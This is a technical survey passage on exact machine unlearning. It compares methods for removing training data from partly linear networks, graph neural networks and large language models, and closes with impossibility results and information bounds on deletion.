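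Even a guarantee that covers adaptive requests may not protect the deleted person's privacy. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) proves that a method can satisfy a stricter version of Gupta and colleagues' definition and still reveal deleted records. One reason is that the retain set can carry information about them. If Alice's record changes a model's answers and this leads Bob to withdraw his, Bob's absence still reveals information about Alice after her record is deleted. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data would not remove that information.

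### Making the deletable part linear

Golatkar and colleagues built the partly linear network described earlier, which Gupta and colleagues consider safe against adaptive requests. Its output is

$$f(x) = f_{w_c}(x) + \nabla_w f_{w_c}(x)\cdot w_u,$$

where the core weights $w_c$ depend only on the core data, which nobody will ask to delete, and the user weights $w_u$ hold everything the model has learned from users. Setting $w_u$ to zero removes all the user data completely and leaves the core network intact.

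Deleting only some of the user data requires a Newton step. Golatkar and colleagues approximate it by using SGD to minimise another quadratic function, then add noise to mask the remaining error. This takes two or three passes over the data, compared with 50 for retraining the user weights, so each request is 16 to 25 times as fast. Their upper limit on the information left in the weights falls as the noise increases and rises with the share of data deleted.

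The speed-up doesn't depend on how many shards a deletion request affects. Golatkar and colleagues deleted 10% of the user data in ten equal requests. In a dataset of 30,000 images, each request would remove 300, and SISA with 20 shards would almost certainly have to retrain every sub-model. After the deletions, their network took about as long to relearn the deleted images as a network that had never seen them.

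The results depended on the choice of core data. For a dataset of aircraft photographs, adding 30% of them to the ImageNet core data made the model more accurate and left less information after deletion. Those photographs then had to stay permanently, because deleting one would mean retraining the core network and refitting the user weights.

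## Why do graph neural networks make exact unlearning harder?

Sharding works for photographs because a network can process each one separately. A graph neural network might classify a scientific paper using the words in that paper and in the papers it cites. One paper's data therefore enter the computation for many others, so deleting it means removing its data from those computations as well as dropping it as a training example.

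### How far one node's data travel

The items in a graph are *nodes* and the links between them are *edges*. The network keeps a list of numbers $h_u$ for each node $u$, which starts out as the node's own features. Each layer then updates the list by *message passing*, which Wang, Huai and Wang (2023), in *Inductive Graph Unlearning*, write as

$$h_u^{(k+1)} = \text{UPDATE}^{(k)}\Big(h_u^{(k)},\ \text{AGGR}^{(k)}\big(\{h_v^{(k)} : v\in N(u)\}\big)\Big).$$

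Here $N(u)$ is the set of $u$'s neighbours. AGGR combines their numbers, for example by averaging, and UPDATE usually applies learned weights and a non-linear function.

Suppose three papers form a chain A–B–C, each with one feature, whose values are 1, 2 and 6. Each layer replaces a paper's value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. After one layer, A has the value 1.5 and B has 3, so after two layers A has 2.25. Without C, A and B would both have 1.5 after one layer, so A would still have 1.5 after two. Deleting C therefore changes A's value, although no edge joins them.

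The number of affected nodes grows quickly with depth. In a tree-like graph where every node has 10 neighbours, each node has 90 others two steps away and 810 three steps away. In a two-layer network, deleting one node changes the inputs of up to $1+10+90=101$ nodes, counting the node itself. With three layers, the number rises to 911. The effect can travel one step further in a graph convolutional network (GCN), because it also scales each message by the sender's number of edges.

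Large deletion requests can affect most of a real graph. Gaur and Sharma (2026), in *Closed-Form Node Classification with Exact Graph Unlearning*, deleted 1,000 of the 19,717 nodes in PubMed, a citation graph, which affected 42% of the nodes. In WikiCS, a graph of 11,701 linked Wikipedia articles, deleting 1,000 nodes affected 97%.

When training examples are separate, deleting one removes one term from the total loss. On a graph, it also changes the terms for other nodes. Let $G$ be the original graph, $G'$ the graph without node $u$, and $R$ the other training nodes that the deletion affects. The total loss $F$ becomes

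$$F'(w) = F(w) - \ell_u(w;G) + \sum_{v\in R}\big[\ell_v(w;G')-\ell_v(w;G)\big].$$

When examples are separate, a developer could compute the gradient for a Newton step from the deleted example alone. On a graph, the developer also needs the gradients for every node in $R$, before and after the deletion. Message passing causes this complication even when the loss is convex.

### Nodes, edges and features

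In *Graph Unlearning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of request. A node request removes a person's features and all their edges, as when someone closes a social media account. An edge request removes one relationship but keeps both people in the graph. Wang and colleagues add feature requests, which remove a node's features but keep its edges. A hospital might use a feature request to remove a sensitive medical attribute.

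In the tree-like graph with two layers of averaging, deleting a node or its features affects up to 101 nodes. Deleting an edge affects up to 20, the two nodes it joined and their 18 other neighbours. With three layers, deleting an edge affects up to 182.

### What sharding does to a graph

A developer could apply SISA to a graph by assigning nodes to shards at random and discarding every edge between shards. The sub-models would then be independent, but most of the edges would be lost. With $S$ equal shards, an edge survives with probability of about $1/S$. Cora, a small citation graph, has 2,166 training nodes and roughly 3,500 edges between them. Dividing it into 20 random shards leaves each shard with about 108 nodes and, on average, fewer than 10 edges.

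Chen and colleagues designed GraphEraser to keep more of the edges. It offers two ways to divide the graph, both of which limit shard size. Without a limit, an ordinary community-finding algorithm produced shards of 2 to 113 nodes on Cora. Large shards take longer to retrain, and a random deletion is more likely to fall in one.

The first method, *balanced label propagation*, starts by dividing the nodes into shards at random. It counts how many neighbours each node has in each shard, then moves nodes to the shards where they have the most neighbours, starting with the highest counts and skipping full shards. It repeats this up to 30 times. The second, *balanced embedding k-means*, uses a pretrained graph network to turn each node into a point that reflects its features and its position in the graph. It then groups nearby points, skipping full groups.

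GraphEraser also learns a weight for each sub-model. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1, and minimise the loss of the combined prediction on a sample of training nodes. For a GCN on Cora with the first kind of shard, majority voting gave 31.9% accuracy, averaging gave 59.0%, and learned weights gave 67.6%.

The table compares GraphEraser with retraining a single network and with random shards, using learned weights for all the sharded models. GAT is a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The last column shows results for an ordinary dense network, which ignores the edges.

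| Data and network | Single network | Random shards | Label propagation | Embedding k-means | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 73.9% | 50.9% | 67.6% | 49.3% | 65.7% |
| Cora, GAT | 82.3% | 70.6% | 72.7% | 75.4% | 65.7% |
| Physics, GCN | 94.7% | 74.7% | 85.8% | 81.5% | 95.0% |
| Physics, GAT | 95.5% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.5% | 95.0% |

On Cora, the GCN with random shards did worse than a dense network that ignored the edges. GraphEraser recovered much of the lost performance if the developer chose the right kind of shard for the network. In Physics, however, a graph of authors linked by joint papers, the authors' features alone are enough to classify them. The dense network matched or beat every version of GraphEraser on three of the five graphs, including Physics. A developer with such data could leave out the edges, and deleting one node would then not affect any other node's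 inputs.

Chen and colleagues measured speed by averaging the time for 100 separate requests, each to delete one node. GraphEraser was about 4 times as fast as full retraining on Cora, which was split into 20 shards, and 36 times as fast on Physics, which was split into 100. These figures exclude the time to divide the graph initially, which was up to 8 minutes on Physics. Deleting an edge between two shards requires no retraining, because no sub-model was trained on it.

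As with SISA, the advantage disappears when a request affects many shards. *Certified Signed Graph Unlearning* (2025) reports times for 2.5% deletions on four graphs whose edges can be positive or negative. On three of them, GraphEraser took 12% to 55% longer than retraining, and on the fourth it took about a third less time.

### Is GraphEraser exact?

*GraphToxin* (2025) describes GraphEraser as a pioneering exact method, but Chen and colleagues, who developed it, call it approximate. GraphEraser retrains the affected sub-model without the deleted node but does not divide the graph into shards again, so the shards still depend on the deleted data.

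Suppose Carol is the only link between Alice and Bob, and label propagation puts all three in one shard. After Carol is deleted, Alice and Bob still share a shard, although the remaining graph gives no reason to group them. The limit on shard size can also leave a trace of Carol. If she took the last place in a shard, someone else was assigned to another shard and stays there after her deletion.

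The learned weights may also carry information about deleted nodes. GraphEraser relearns them only if the deleted node was in the sample used to fit them. But the weights were fitted to the predictions of the old sub-models, one of which had trained on the deleted node. The pretrained network used to create the second kind of shard raises the same problem if its training data included that node.

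Chen and colleagues tested how much the old division of the graph reveals about deleted nodes. Their attack compared the models before and after deletion to identify which nodes had been removed. Its AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination, was 0.509 to 0.520 against GraphEraser and 0.508 to 0.517 when they divided the graph again and retrained everything. The difference is tiny, but the attack barely beat guessing in either case, so it is a weak test of whether the old shards reveal anything about the deleted nodes.

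They also argue that keeping the division may satisfy the law, because it is a form of preprocessing and a search engine that removes a result does not have to rerun its ranking on the raw data. Even if a court agreed, the distribution of models would still differ from the one retraining produces.

A developer can restore exactness by assigning each node to a shard independently at random, but this again loses the edges between shards. Alternatively, the developer can divide the graph again after every deletion and retrain each shard whose members change, which could be most of them.

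### Graphs that were not visible during training

GraphEraser assumes a fixed graph, in which the nodes to be classified are already present during training, but without their labels. Their features and edges help the sub-models. A bank's fraud model doesn't get this help with new transactions, because they don't exist yet during training.

Wang and colleagues designed GUIDE for this *inductive* setting. It divides the graph into shards with similar sizes and mixes of labels, since a sub-model trained on few fraudulent transactions will be bad at recognising them. It then adds artificial neighbours to replace the ones each node lost. The artificial neighbours' features can be all zeros, a copy of the node's own features, or the node's features multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. Finally, it gives more weight to sub-models whose shards are similar in structure to the new graph.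 It can calculate each shard's similarity score separately, without learning the scores from training data.

Across 24 combinations of network and dataset, GUIDE closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between random shards and a single network, while the two versions of GraphEraser closed 20% and 24%. For GraphSAGE, another common graph network, accuracy on Cora was 53.7% with random shards, 72.3% with GUIDE and 92.7% with a single network.

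Most of the large gap that remains probably comes from training each sub-model on so few nodes. In a further test on Cora, using one version of GUIDE's shards, GraphSAGE was 60.0% accurate without artificial neighbours and 71.3% with the default kind. Restoring the true neighbours raised accuracy only to 77.3%.

Wang and colleagues also call their method, GUIDE, approximate because it keeps the original division of the graph into shards after a deletion. The artificial neighbours can also retain information about a deleted node, because GUIDE records each node's original number of neighbours and does not update it when another shard changes. If Alice and Carol are in different shards, Alice keeps an artificial neighbour in Carol's place after Carol is deleted. Removing this trace would require retraining Alice's shard too.

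*OpenGU* (Fan, Ai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 16 graph unlearning methods, tested how well models predict missing edges after 10% of the known edges are deleted. On Cora, the sharding methods GraphEraser and GUIDE had AUCs of 0.67 and 0.64, compared with 0.85 for GIF, an approximate method based on influence functions. Sharding is especially harmful in this task because the edges it discards are the training examples. GUIDE also ran out of memory on two larger graphs in the node classification tests.

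### Exact removal with fixed message passing

Exact removal from a graph takes much less computation if the messages involve no learned weights. Gaur and Sharma first average the features over each node's surroundings a fixed number of times. They then fit a linear model to the results by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. If the rows of $H$ are the averaged features of the training nodes and $Y$ contains their labels, the weights are

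$$W = (H^\top H + \alpha I)^{-1}H^\top Y,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. As in Cao and Yang's method, the weights depend on the data only through sums. Deleting a node changes the rows of $H$ for nodes within reach, so the developer subtracts their old contributions from $H^\top H$ and $H^\top Y$, adds the new ones, and solves for $W$ again. The result is the same as retraining, apart from rounding errors.

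On ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers, this took about 2 milliseconds for requests to remove nodes, edges or features, 21 to 45 times as fast as recalculating everything. The largest difference from retraining was about $10^{-15}$ in 64-bit arithmetic but up to $10^{-3}$ in 32-bit arithmetic, because the GPU added the numbers in a different order.

On Cora, the simple model reached 84.0% accuracy, close to the 85.1% of a carefully tuned GCN. Gaur and Sharma report 71.9% accuracy on ogbn-arxiv, but with a different version of their method. That version compares pairs of nodes, so the fast update does not apply to it.

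Averaging works less well when neighbours usually have different labels. For such graphs, Gaur and Sharma stack several ridge regressions and pass each one's predictions into the next round of averaging. Deleting a node changes the first regression's weights and therefore its predictions for every node in the graph, so the developer has to recalculate all the later layers. On Roman-empire, a graph of words linked by grammar, this model scored 83.0%, compared with 91.5% for a deep GCN. A trained two-layer network scored 83.7%, so Gaur and Sharma attribute the deep GCN's lead to its depth rather than to gradient descent.

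Even exact removal may not hide a deleted relationship, because the remaining nodes and edges can still provide evidence of it. Gaur and Sharma used their exact models to measure how much approximate methods add to this leakage. On Cora and another citation graph, an attack that tries to recover deleted edges had an AUC 0.11 to 0.18 higher against the approximate methods than against exact retraining.

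### Certified methods and linear models

The best-known certified method for graphs also requires a linear model. *Certified Graph Unlearning* (2022) proves its guarantee for simple graph convolution (SGC), which is a GCN without the non-linear functions. Message passing is then a fixed calculation, and training only fits a linear classifier whose loss has a unique minimum. The method extends Guo and colleagues' certified removal to requests to remove nodes, edges or features. Its proof must bound the gradient left after the correction, even though one deletion changes the inputs of many nodes.

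*Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning* (2024) notes that the guarantee also covers versions of SGC based on generalized PageRank, which give different weights to information from different distances. The guarantee does not cover ordinary graph networks with non-linear layers. *Unlearning Inversion Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) mentions another method, CEU, which has theoretical bounds for edge removal.

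The restriction to linear models can reduce accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' inductive tests, SGC was much less accurate than the best graph networks. The certified method can also be slow. In Fan and colleagues' node classification tests, it ran out of time on three of the nine graphs.

In some graph problems, the training examples don't depend on each other. In molecule classification, for instance, each example is a separate graph. *Unlearning Graph Classifiers with Limited Data Resources* (2022) calculates each graph's features with a fixed procedure, so deleting a node from one graph doesn't change the features of the others.

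### Estimating the influence of an edge

Influence functions need an extra term on graphs because deleting an edge changes both the trained weights and the messages that the network passes when it makes a prediction. In the chain A–B–C, removing C lowered B's value from 3 to 1.5, even though the example had no trained weights.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, account for both effects. Let $f(\theta, A)$ be the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a validation set, where $\theta$ contains the weights and $A$ records the edges. If $\epsilon$ controls the strength of one edge, the chain rule gives

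$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon} = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta f^\top\,\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\epsilon}}_{\text{change in weights}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial A}\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial\epsilon}}_{\text{change in messages}}.$$

Earlier graph influence functions, including GIF, left out the second term and assumed a convex loss. For the first term, Heo and colleagues adapt the proximal Bregman response function to edges. This function describes weights near the trained ones that fit the original graph less well and the edited graph better.

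In tests on a four-layer GCN trained on Cora, the two terms were similar in size and only weakly correlated, so neither could replace the other. The predictions had a correlation of up to 0.95 with the measured effects of adding or deleting an edge, and still 0.84 when Heo and colleagues added 100 edges at once. GIF's correlations were only 0.09 for a measure of how much distant nodes affect one another and 0.14 for a measure of how much linked nodes differ.

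These figures compare the two methods against different targets. For GIF, the measured effect came from retraining on the edited graph from the original starting weights, whereas for their own method, Heo and colleagues fine-tuned the trained network on the objective that their formula approximates. The high correlations therefore show that the formula approximates that objective, but Bae and colleagues found that such a formula may not predict the effect of retraining from scratch.

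Estimating the message term is useful for screening thousands of possible edits. A developer who already knows which edge to delete can instead run the trained network on the edited graph to get the exact change in its output at the current weights. To unlearn the edge, the developer still has to remove its effect on those weights.

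## Can large language models be unlearned exactly?

Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and fine-tuning adapts it with a smaller dataset. Several methods can remove fine-tuning data exactly, and some take far less computation than repeating the fine-tuning. But every known method for exactly removing a single document from the shared pretraining data has to repeat the training from a point before the model first saw that document.

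### Replaying the run without the deleted examples

A developer who has recorded every random choice in a training run can repeat the run with the deleted examples blanked out. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that does this, and a 2026 revision reports tests on models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

During training, the system writes a 32-byte record for each microbatch, a small group of examples processed together. The record contains the random seed, the learning rate, the optimizer update number, the microbatch size, a flag that marks whether an update follows, and two error-detection codes. A separate file lists the examples' identifiers in order. Neither file contains any training text. For the largest model, the two files took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint.

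To delete a forget set, the developer takes three steps:

1. Load the latest checkpoint from before the model first used any of the deleted examples.
2. Copy the training data without those examples.
3. Repeat the rest of the run from the log, and wherever a deleted example used to be, insert a dummy sequence that has a weight of zero in the loss.

A later checkpoint would not work, because its weights and the optimizer's running averages already reflect the deleted examples.

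The loss also has to be a sum over examples. If it were an average, blanking one example out of four could multiply the gradients of the other three by 4/3. When every example in an update is blank, the system skips the update, because AdamW would otherwise still change the weights through its running averages and weight decay.

In theory, the result must be exact, because two runs that start from the same state and perform the same arithmetic at each step will end in the same state. The experiments test whether this holds in real software. Abdullah X compared each replay with a separate reference run that also blanked the deleted examples but still had them in its data store.

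For Pythia 2.8B, the deletion covered 1,013 of 20,256 training sequences, and all 2,775,208,960 numbers in the model matched the reference bit for bit. For Llama 3.2 1B, it covered 400 of 4,000 questions and answers from TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, and all 1,498,482,688 numbers matched. The optimizer states matched too. But the replay and the reference share most of their code, so the comparison would not reveal a bug that affected both.

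Each run used a single GPU with fixed software. Large models train on many GPUs, and Abdullah X has not shown that replay stays exact in that setting. Both models began from published pretrained weights, so the replay covers only the additional training.

The exact deletion barely changed the Llama model's behavior. The average probability it gave to the correct answers in the forget set was 0.168 before the deletion and 0.167 after. It gave the correct answers in the retained set about the same probability, 0.165, while a separately trained reference model gave them 0.880, so the short fine-tuning run had probably taught the model little about either set.

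### How much of the run must be repeated?

Suppose a run makes one pass through $T$ examples, and the developer has to delete $m$ of them, which lie at random positions. The other $T-m$ examples fall into $m+1$ gaps: one before the first deleted example, one after the last, and the rest in between. By symmetry, all the gaps have the same expected length, so the expected position of the first deleted example is

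$$\mathbb{E}[K] = \frac{T-m}{m+1} + 1 = \frac{T+1}{m+1}.$$

Even with a checkpoint immediately before that position, the expected share of the run to repeat is

$$\frac{T-\mathbb{E}[K]+1}{T} = \frac{T+1}{T}\cdot\frac{m}{m+1} \approx \frac{m}{m+1}.$$

The expected share of training that must be replayed is 50% for one deletion, 95% for twenty and 99.9% for the 1,013 deletions from Pythia 2.8B. The Pythia replay took 3,136 seconds, only slightly less than the 3,183 seconds of the original run.

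Training for several epochs reduces the saving further, as it does with Ullah and colleagues' algorithm. The Llama run had five epochs, so a single random deletion would require repeating about 90% of the run on average.

Replay saves more computation when the deleted examples all come late in training. In one test on Pythia 160M, a smaller model, replay had to repeat only 41% of the updates. A developer who expects deletion requests from one source could therefore train on that source last.

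### Three ways to train without the data

"Training without the deleted examples" can mean at least three procedures. The developer can leave blank slots, as the replay does, or drop the examples and process shorter batches. The developer can also move the remaining examples up to fill the gaps, which changes the contents of later batches and can reduce the number of updates.

Abdullah X ran all three on Pythia 160M with the same retained examples. The table gives the distance between the final weights and those of the reference run, which used blank slots.

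| Deleted examples | Blank slots | Shorter batches | Refilled batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, early in training | 0 | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 1%, in the middle | 0 | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 1%, late in training | 0 | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 5%, at random | 0 | 3.24 | 3.19 |

The zeros are not evidence that blank slots are the best method, because the reference also used blank slots. If the reference had used refilled batches, the replay would have failed the same test. An owner who claims exact deletion therefore has to specify which program the result matches.

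Training with refilled batches is closest to what people usually mean by retraining from scratch. A training script given only the retain set will fill its batches, because it has no record of how many examples were removed or where they were. The replay is exact in a narrower sense, because it reproduces one particular run with the removed examples' positions left empty. The resulting model does not generally have the same distribution as one produced by ordinary training on the retain set.

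The log also keeps the identifiers of deleted examples, which could compromise privacy if they contain names, so Abdullah X suggests replacing them with pseudonyms. An owner who can rewrite both the log and its recorded checksums could still forge the history of the run.

### Adapters that the developer can switch off

SISA avoids such long reruns by training separate sub-models, but pretraining several large language models would take too much computation. Most exact methods for language models instead start from one pretrained model and isolate only the influence of the fine-tuning data. They rely on the assumption that nobody will ask to delete the pretraining data.

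Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, do this with low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter leaves a pretrained weight matrix $\overline{W}$ fixed and adds the product of two small matrices to it:

$$W = \overline{W} + X^\top Y, \qquad X, Y \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times d}.$$

With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Setting $X$ or $Y$ to zero restores the pretrained matrix.

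The S3T method divides the training data into shards and slices, as SISA does. Within each shard, it trains the adapter in the top layer on slice 1, then freezes it and trains the adapter in the next layer on slices 1 and 2, and so on down the network. If someone deletes an example from slice 3 of 4, the developer switches off the third and fourth adapters. The first two were not trained on slice 3, so the model can stay in service without retraining.

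A deletion from slice 1 would disable every adapter, so S3T also trains copies on the slices in other orders. With four slices, the orders might be 1234, 4123, 3412 and 2341. After a deletion from slice 1, the copy trained in the order 2341 still has three working adapters. Because each slice comes first in one copy, a shard fails only when every slice has lost an example. Additional orders can't delay that failure, but they may leave a better model in the meantime.

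Before any deletions, S3T was about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama2-13B scored 51.6% with S3T and 51.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. The largest gap was for Llama2-7B on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, where the scores were 43.0% and 46.3%. The tests of repeated deletion used image classifiers. Over 1,000 requests, deletion took 2.8 times as long with SISA as with S3T, and 25 times as long with full retraining, but S3T needed more training beforehand to produce the extra copies.

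Switching off adapters removes the deleted example's influence completely, but the resulting model differs from a retrained one. In the example with slice 3, the developer loses what the third and fourth adapters had learned from retained data. The model matches one trained on fewer slices until the developer retrains the missing adapters.

*AdapterSwap* (2024) trains one adapter for each group of documents and uses a retrieval model to choose adapters for each query. An organisation can also restrict some adapters to authorised users.

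In *LMEraser*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) confine private data to even smaller components. They keep a pretrained model fixed, group similar private examples into clusters, and train a separate prompt and small classifier for each cluster. They tested this only on image models, where the prompt is a border of adjustable pixels around the picture. A deletion requires retraining one cluster's prompt and classifier, which took 12 seconds on average for CIFAR-100. Deleting half the private images lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 69.5%.

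The clusters come from a random sample of the private data. If the deleted image was in that sample, the developer has to form the clusters again and may then have to retrain many prompts to get an exact result. The public images used for pretraining stay in the model permanently.

### Subtracting one person's contribution

Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for each user makes deletion a matter of subtraction. Let $M_0$ be the pretrained weights and $\tau_i$ the change in the weights after fine-tuning on user $i$'s data. The developer serves the merged model

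$$M = M_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\tau_i$$

and removes user $u$ by subtracting $\tau_u$. The other users' changes never depended on $u$, so the result is the merged model that training without $u$ would have produced, apart from rounding errors. This works however irregular the loss is.

Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, avoid storing every $\tau_i$ by recomputing $\tau_u$ when user $u$ requests deletion. They repeat that user's fine-tuning with the same seeds, software and hardware. The developer therefore has to keep the user's data until the deletion is complete.

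Simple merging works badly with many users because their changes interfere with one another. On TOFU, merging 200 models reduced performance to that of the model before fine-tuning. Earlier remedies gave each user a *mask*, which selected the parts of the merged change that suited that user. But those masks depended on the merged model, so a single deletion required rebuilding all of them.

Kuo and colleagues' method, SIFT-Masks, assigns every weight a random direction, up or down, before training. Fine-tuning can move a weight only in its assigned direction, and each user's mask records which weights moved. Each mask depends only on that user's data and the random directions, so it remains valid when another user leaves. With masks, performance on TOFU stayed at 99%.

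A mask needs one bit per weight, compared with 32 bits for the weight itself. For 500 users, the merged model and masks take up about 16.6 times as much space as one model. Kuo and colleagues report up to 250 times less computation for deletions, but this figure is based on how many users' data the developer must train on again. The saving in training steps is smaller, since removing one user took 20 steps and fine-tuning a single model on everyone's data took at most 800. The initial fine-tuning of 500 separate models took 10,000 steps, so the method saves computation overall only after about a dozen separate requests.

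### Examples in the prompt

A language model can also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning* that exact unlearning then only requires choosing the examples as if the deleted one had never been available.

If the developer picks the prompt's examples at random, replacing a deleted one takes almost no work. For some tasks, grouping the data into clusters and picking the example nearest each cluster's centre works better. A deletion can then move the centres and change which examples are chosen, even if the deleted example was not in the prompt.

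Muresanu and colleagues' method, ERASE, rounds the centres to points on a randomly placed grid, a technique from Ginart and colleagues. A single deletion then rarely changes the rounded centres, with a probability proportional to $1/n$ for a dataset of $n$ examples. Clustering again takes time proportional to $n$. The two factors cancel, so the expected work per deletion doesn't grow with the dataset. It also doesn't depend on the size of the language model.

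The disadvantage is a longer prompt for every query. If $U$ is the computation for a deletion and $I$ the computation for a query, prompting and fine-tuning take equal amounts after $x$ queries per deletion, where

$$x = \frac{U_{\text{fine-tune}} - U_{\text{prompt}}}{I_{\text{prompt}} - I_{\text{fine-tune}}}.$$

On a task about sports, deleting data from the fine-tuned model took $71\times10^{12}$ operations, and deleting it from the prompt took almost none. A query took $20.7\times10^9$ operations with two examples in the prompt and $7.0\times10^9$ with the fine-tuned model. The two methods take the same total computation at about 5,200 queries per deletion, or about 2,600 with four examples in the prompt. A busy service could easily exceed either figure, and fine-tuning would then take less computation overall.

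ERASE was as accurate as fine-tuning on several of 15 difficult tasks and clearly less accurate on others. Muresanu and colleagues could not predict which tasks would suit it. As with adapters, the influence of the pretraining data remains in the weights.

### Separately trained experts

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) confines much larger datasets to separate parts of a model. The model is a *mixture of experts*, in which each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. The developers first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens. Each data owner then trains one expert alongside a frozen copy of the public model, without seeing anyone else's data. Removing a dataset means deleting its expert and the matching row of the router.

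When Shi and colleagues removed the expert for news, the model got worse at writing news but performed almost as well as before on unrelated tasks. To delete a single article exactly, the owner would have to retrain the news expert, which trained on 50 billion tokens. Removing or retraining an expert does not delete any data from the public model.

An optional final step weakens the guarantee by tuning all the router's rows together on public text selected to resemble each private dataset. If an owner later withdraws a dataset, the remaining rows may still reflect it, so exact removal would require repeating this step.

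The table compares a version with four experts, including the public one, with ordinary mixtures of experts trained on all the data together. The scores are averages over 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo without final router tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo with final router tuning | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 |
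| Joint training, twice the computation, all the data | 51.5 |

Confining the data lowered the average by 4 to 5 points compared with joint training on the same data, though joint training used twice as much computation. The full model has eight experts and 37 billion weights, 20 billion of which it uses for each token, so it needs considerably more memory and computation than the original public model.

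### An attempt during pretraining

A dataset with millions of documents can't have one expert per document, so Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, let documents share components. They pretrained a model with a billion weights from scratch on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a separate source.

In the modified part of each layer, 500 units are active for every article, and another 8,000 form a shared pool. The article's title seeds a random number generator that selects 100 units from the pool, and the rest stay off. Two articles share only 1.25 pool units on average, but each pool unit is active for about 75,000 articles.

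An article's own units tend to store the facts that appear only in that article. The common units also receive the training signal for such a fact, but updates from all the other articles interfere with it. Once the article's own units have learned the fact, little error remains to train the common ones.

To unlearn an article, the developer stops activating its units. In tests, the model then lost most facts that appeared only in that article and kept those that other articles supported, much as a model retrained without the article did. On four general benchmarks, the model averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for a standard model of the same size.

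In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on web text and the Harry Potter books, then switched off the units for the books. They fine-tuned it on part of the books to test whether it would recover the rest. It relearned the books at about the same rate as a model that had never seen them. A standard model that had unlearned the books by an approximate method recovered them within 10 steps.

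The match with retraining is close but not exact. The common units and the attention layers train on every article, so an article can leave traces there, and there is no proven limit on their size. The measured leakage was small, but it grew slightly when articles had more units in common. Switching off an article's units also leaves their weights in the model, so anyone with a copy of the model and the article's title could turn them back on. The developer can prevent this by setting those weights to zero, which slightly damages what the model learned from other articles that use the same units.

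Before training begins, the developer must also decide what counts as a source. If each source is a whole article, a request to delete one paragraph, or everything about one person, doesn't match the way the data was divided. Ghosal and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

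## Is the cost of retraining unavoidable?

Exactly removing data from an ordinary neural network still requires repeating much of its training, and nobody knows whether this is a real limit or whether a faster method exists. Several impossibility results about unlearning have been proved, but they mostly concern algorithms that have too little information. They don't establish how much computation an algorithm needs when it has the data, the checkpoints and the training log.

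### Unlearning without the retained data

Radić and colleagues study unlearners that receive only the trained model and the forget set. Their simplest example is a *threshold learner*, which finds the smallest number with a positive label in its training data and classifies every number at or above it as positive. Suppose one dataset has positive examples at 3, 5 and 9, and another has them at 3, 8 and 9. Training returns a threshold of 3 on both. Deleting the example at 3 and retraining gives a threshold of 5 on the first dataset and 8 on the second. An unlearner given only the old threshold and the deleted example can't determine which is correct.

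Allowing a small error doesn't help much. Suppose the reference is the retrained threshold plus a little noise, so that it lands close to the correct number at least 99% of the time. The unlearner gets the same input whether the correct threshold is 5 or 8, so its output has the same distribution in both cases. The output can't be close to both numbers at once, so it is close to at least one of them at most half the time. Suppose that number is 5. The unlearner then misses 5 at least 50% of the time, while the reference misses it at most 1% of the time. With $\delta = 0$, certified unlearning requires $0.5 \le e^{\varepsilon}\times 0.01$, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 3.9. A more precise reference raises this lower bound.

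Many other learners have the same problem. Radić and colleagues prove this for any learner that makes as few training errors as possible, provided that at most a fixed number $\tau$ of labelled examples is needed to single out each model in its class. Their forget set contains $\tau+1$ copies of each example in a set that singles out a model $h_0$. Their retain set contains at most $\tau$ examples, which single out another model, $h_1$. On all the data together, $h_0$ makes at most $\tau$ errors and every other model makes at least $\tau+1$, so training returns $h_0$. After the deletion, retraining returns $h_1$. If the retain set singled out $h_2$ instead, training would still return $h_0$, but retraining would return $h_2$. The proof has little bearing on small deletions from neural networks, because its forget set is more than half of the data and SGD does not guarantee the fewest possible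 errors.

A model can support deletion by carrying more information than its predictions need. If $n$ examples are spread over $N$ possible positions, the trained threshold contains $\log_2(N/n)$ bits of information about suitably chosen data. To support the exact deletion of up to $m$ examples, where $m$ is at most $n/2$, the model must contain at least

$$m\,\log_2(N/n)$$

bits. With 1,000 examples and 1,024,000 positions, the threshold alone contains 10 bits, but a model that supports 500 deletions needs at least 5,000.

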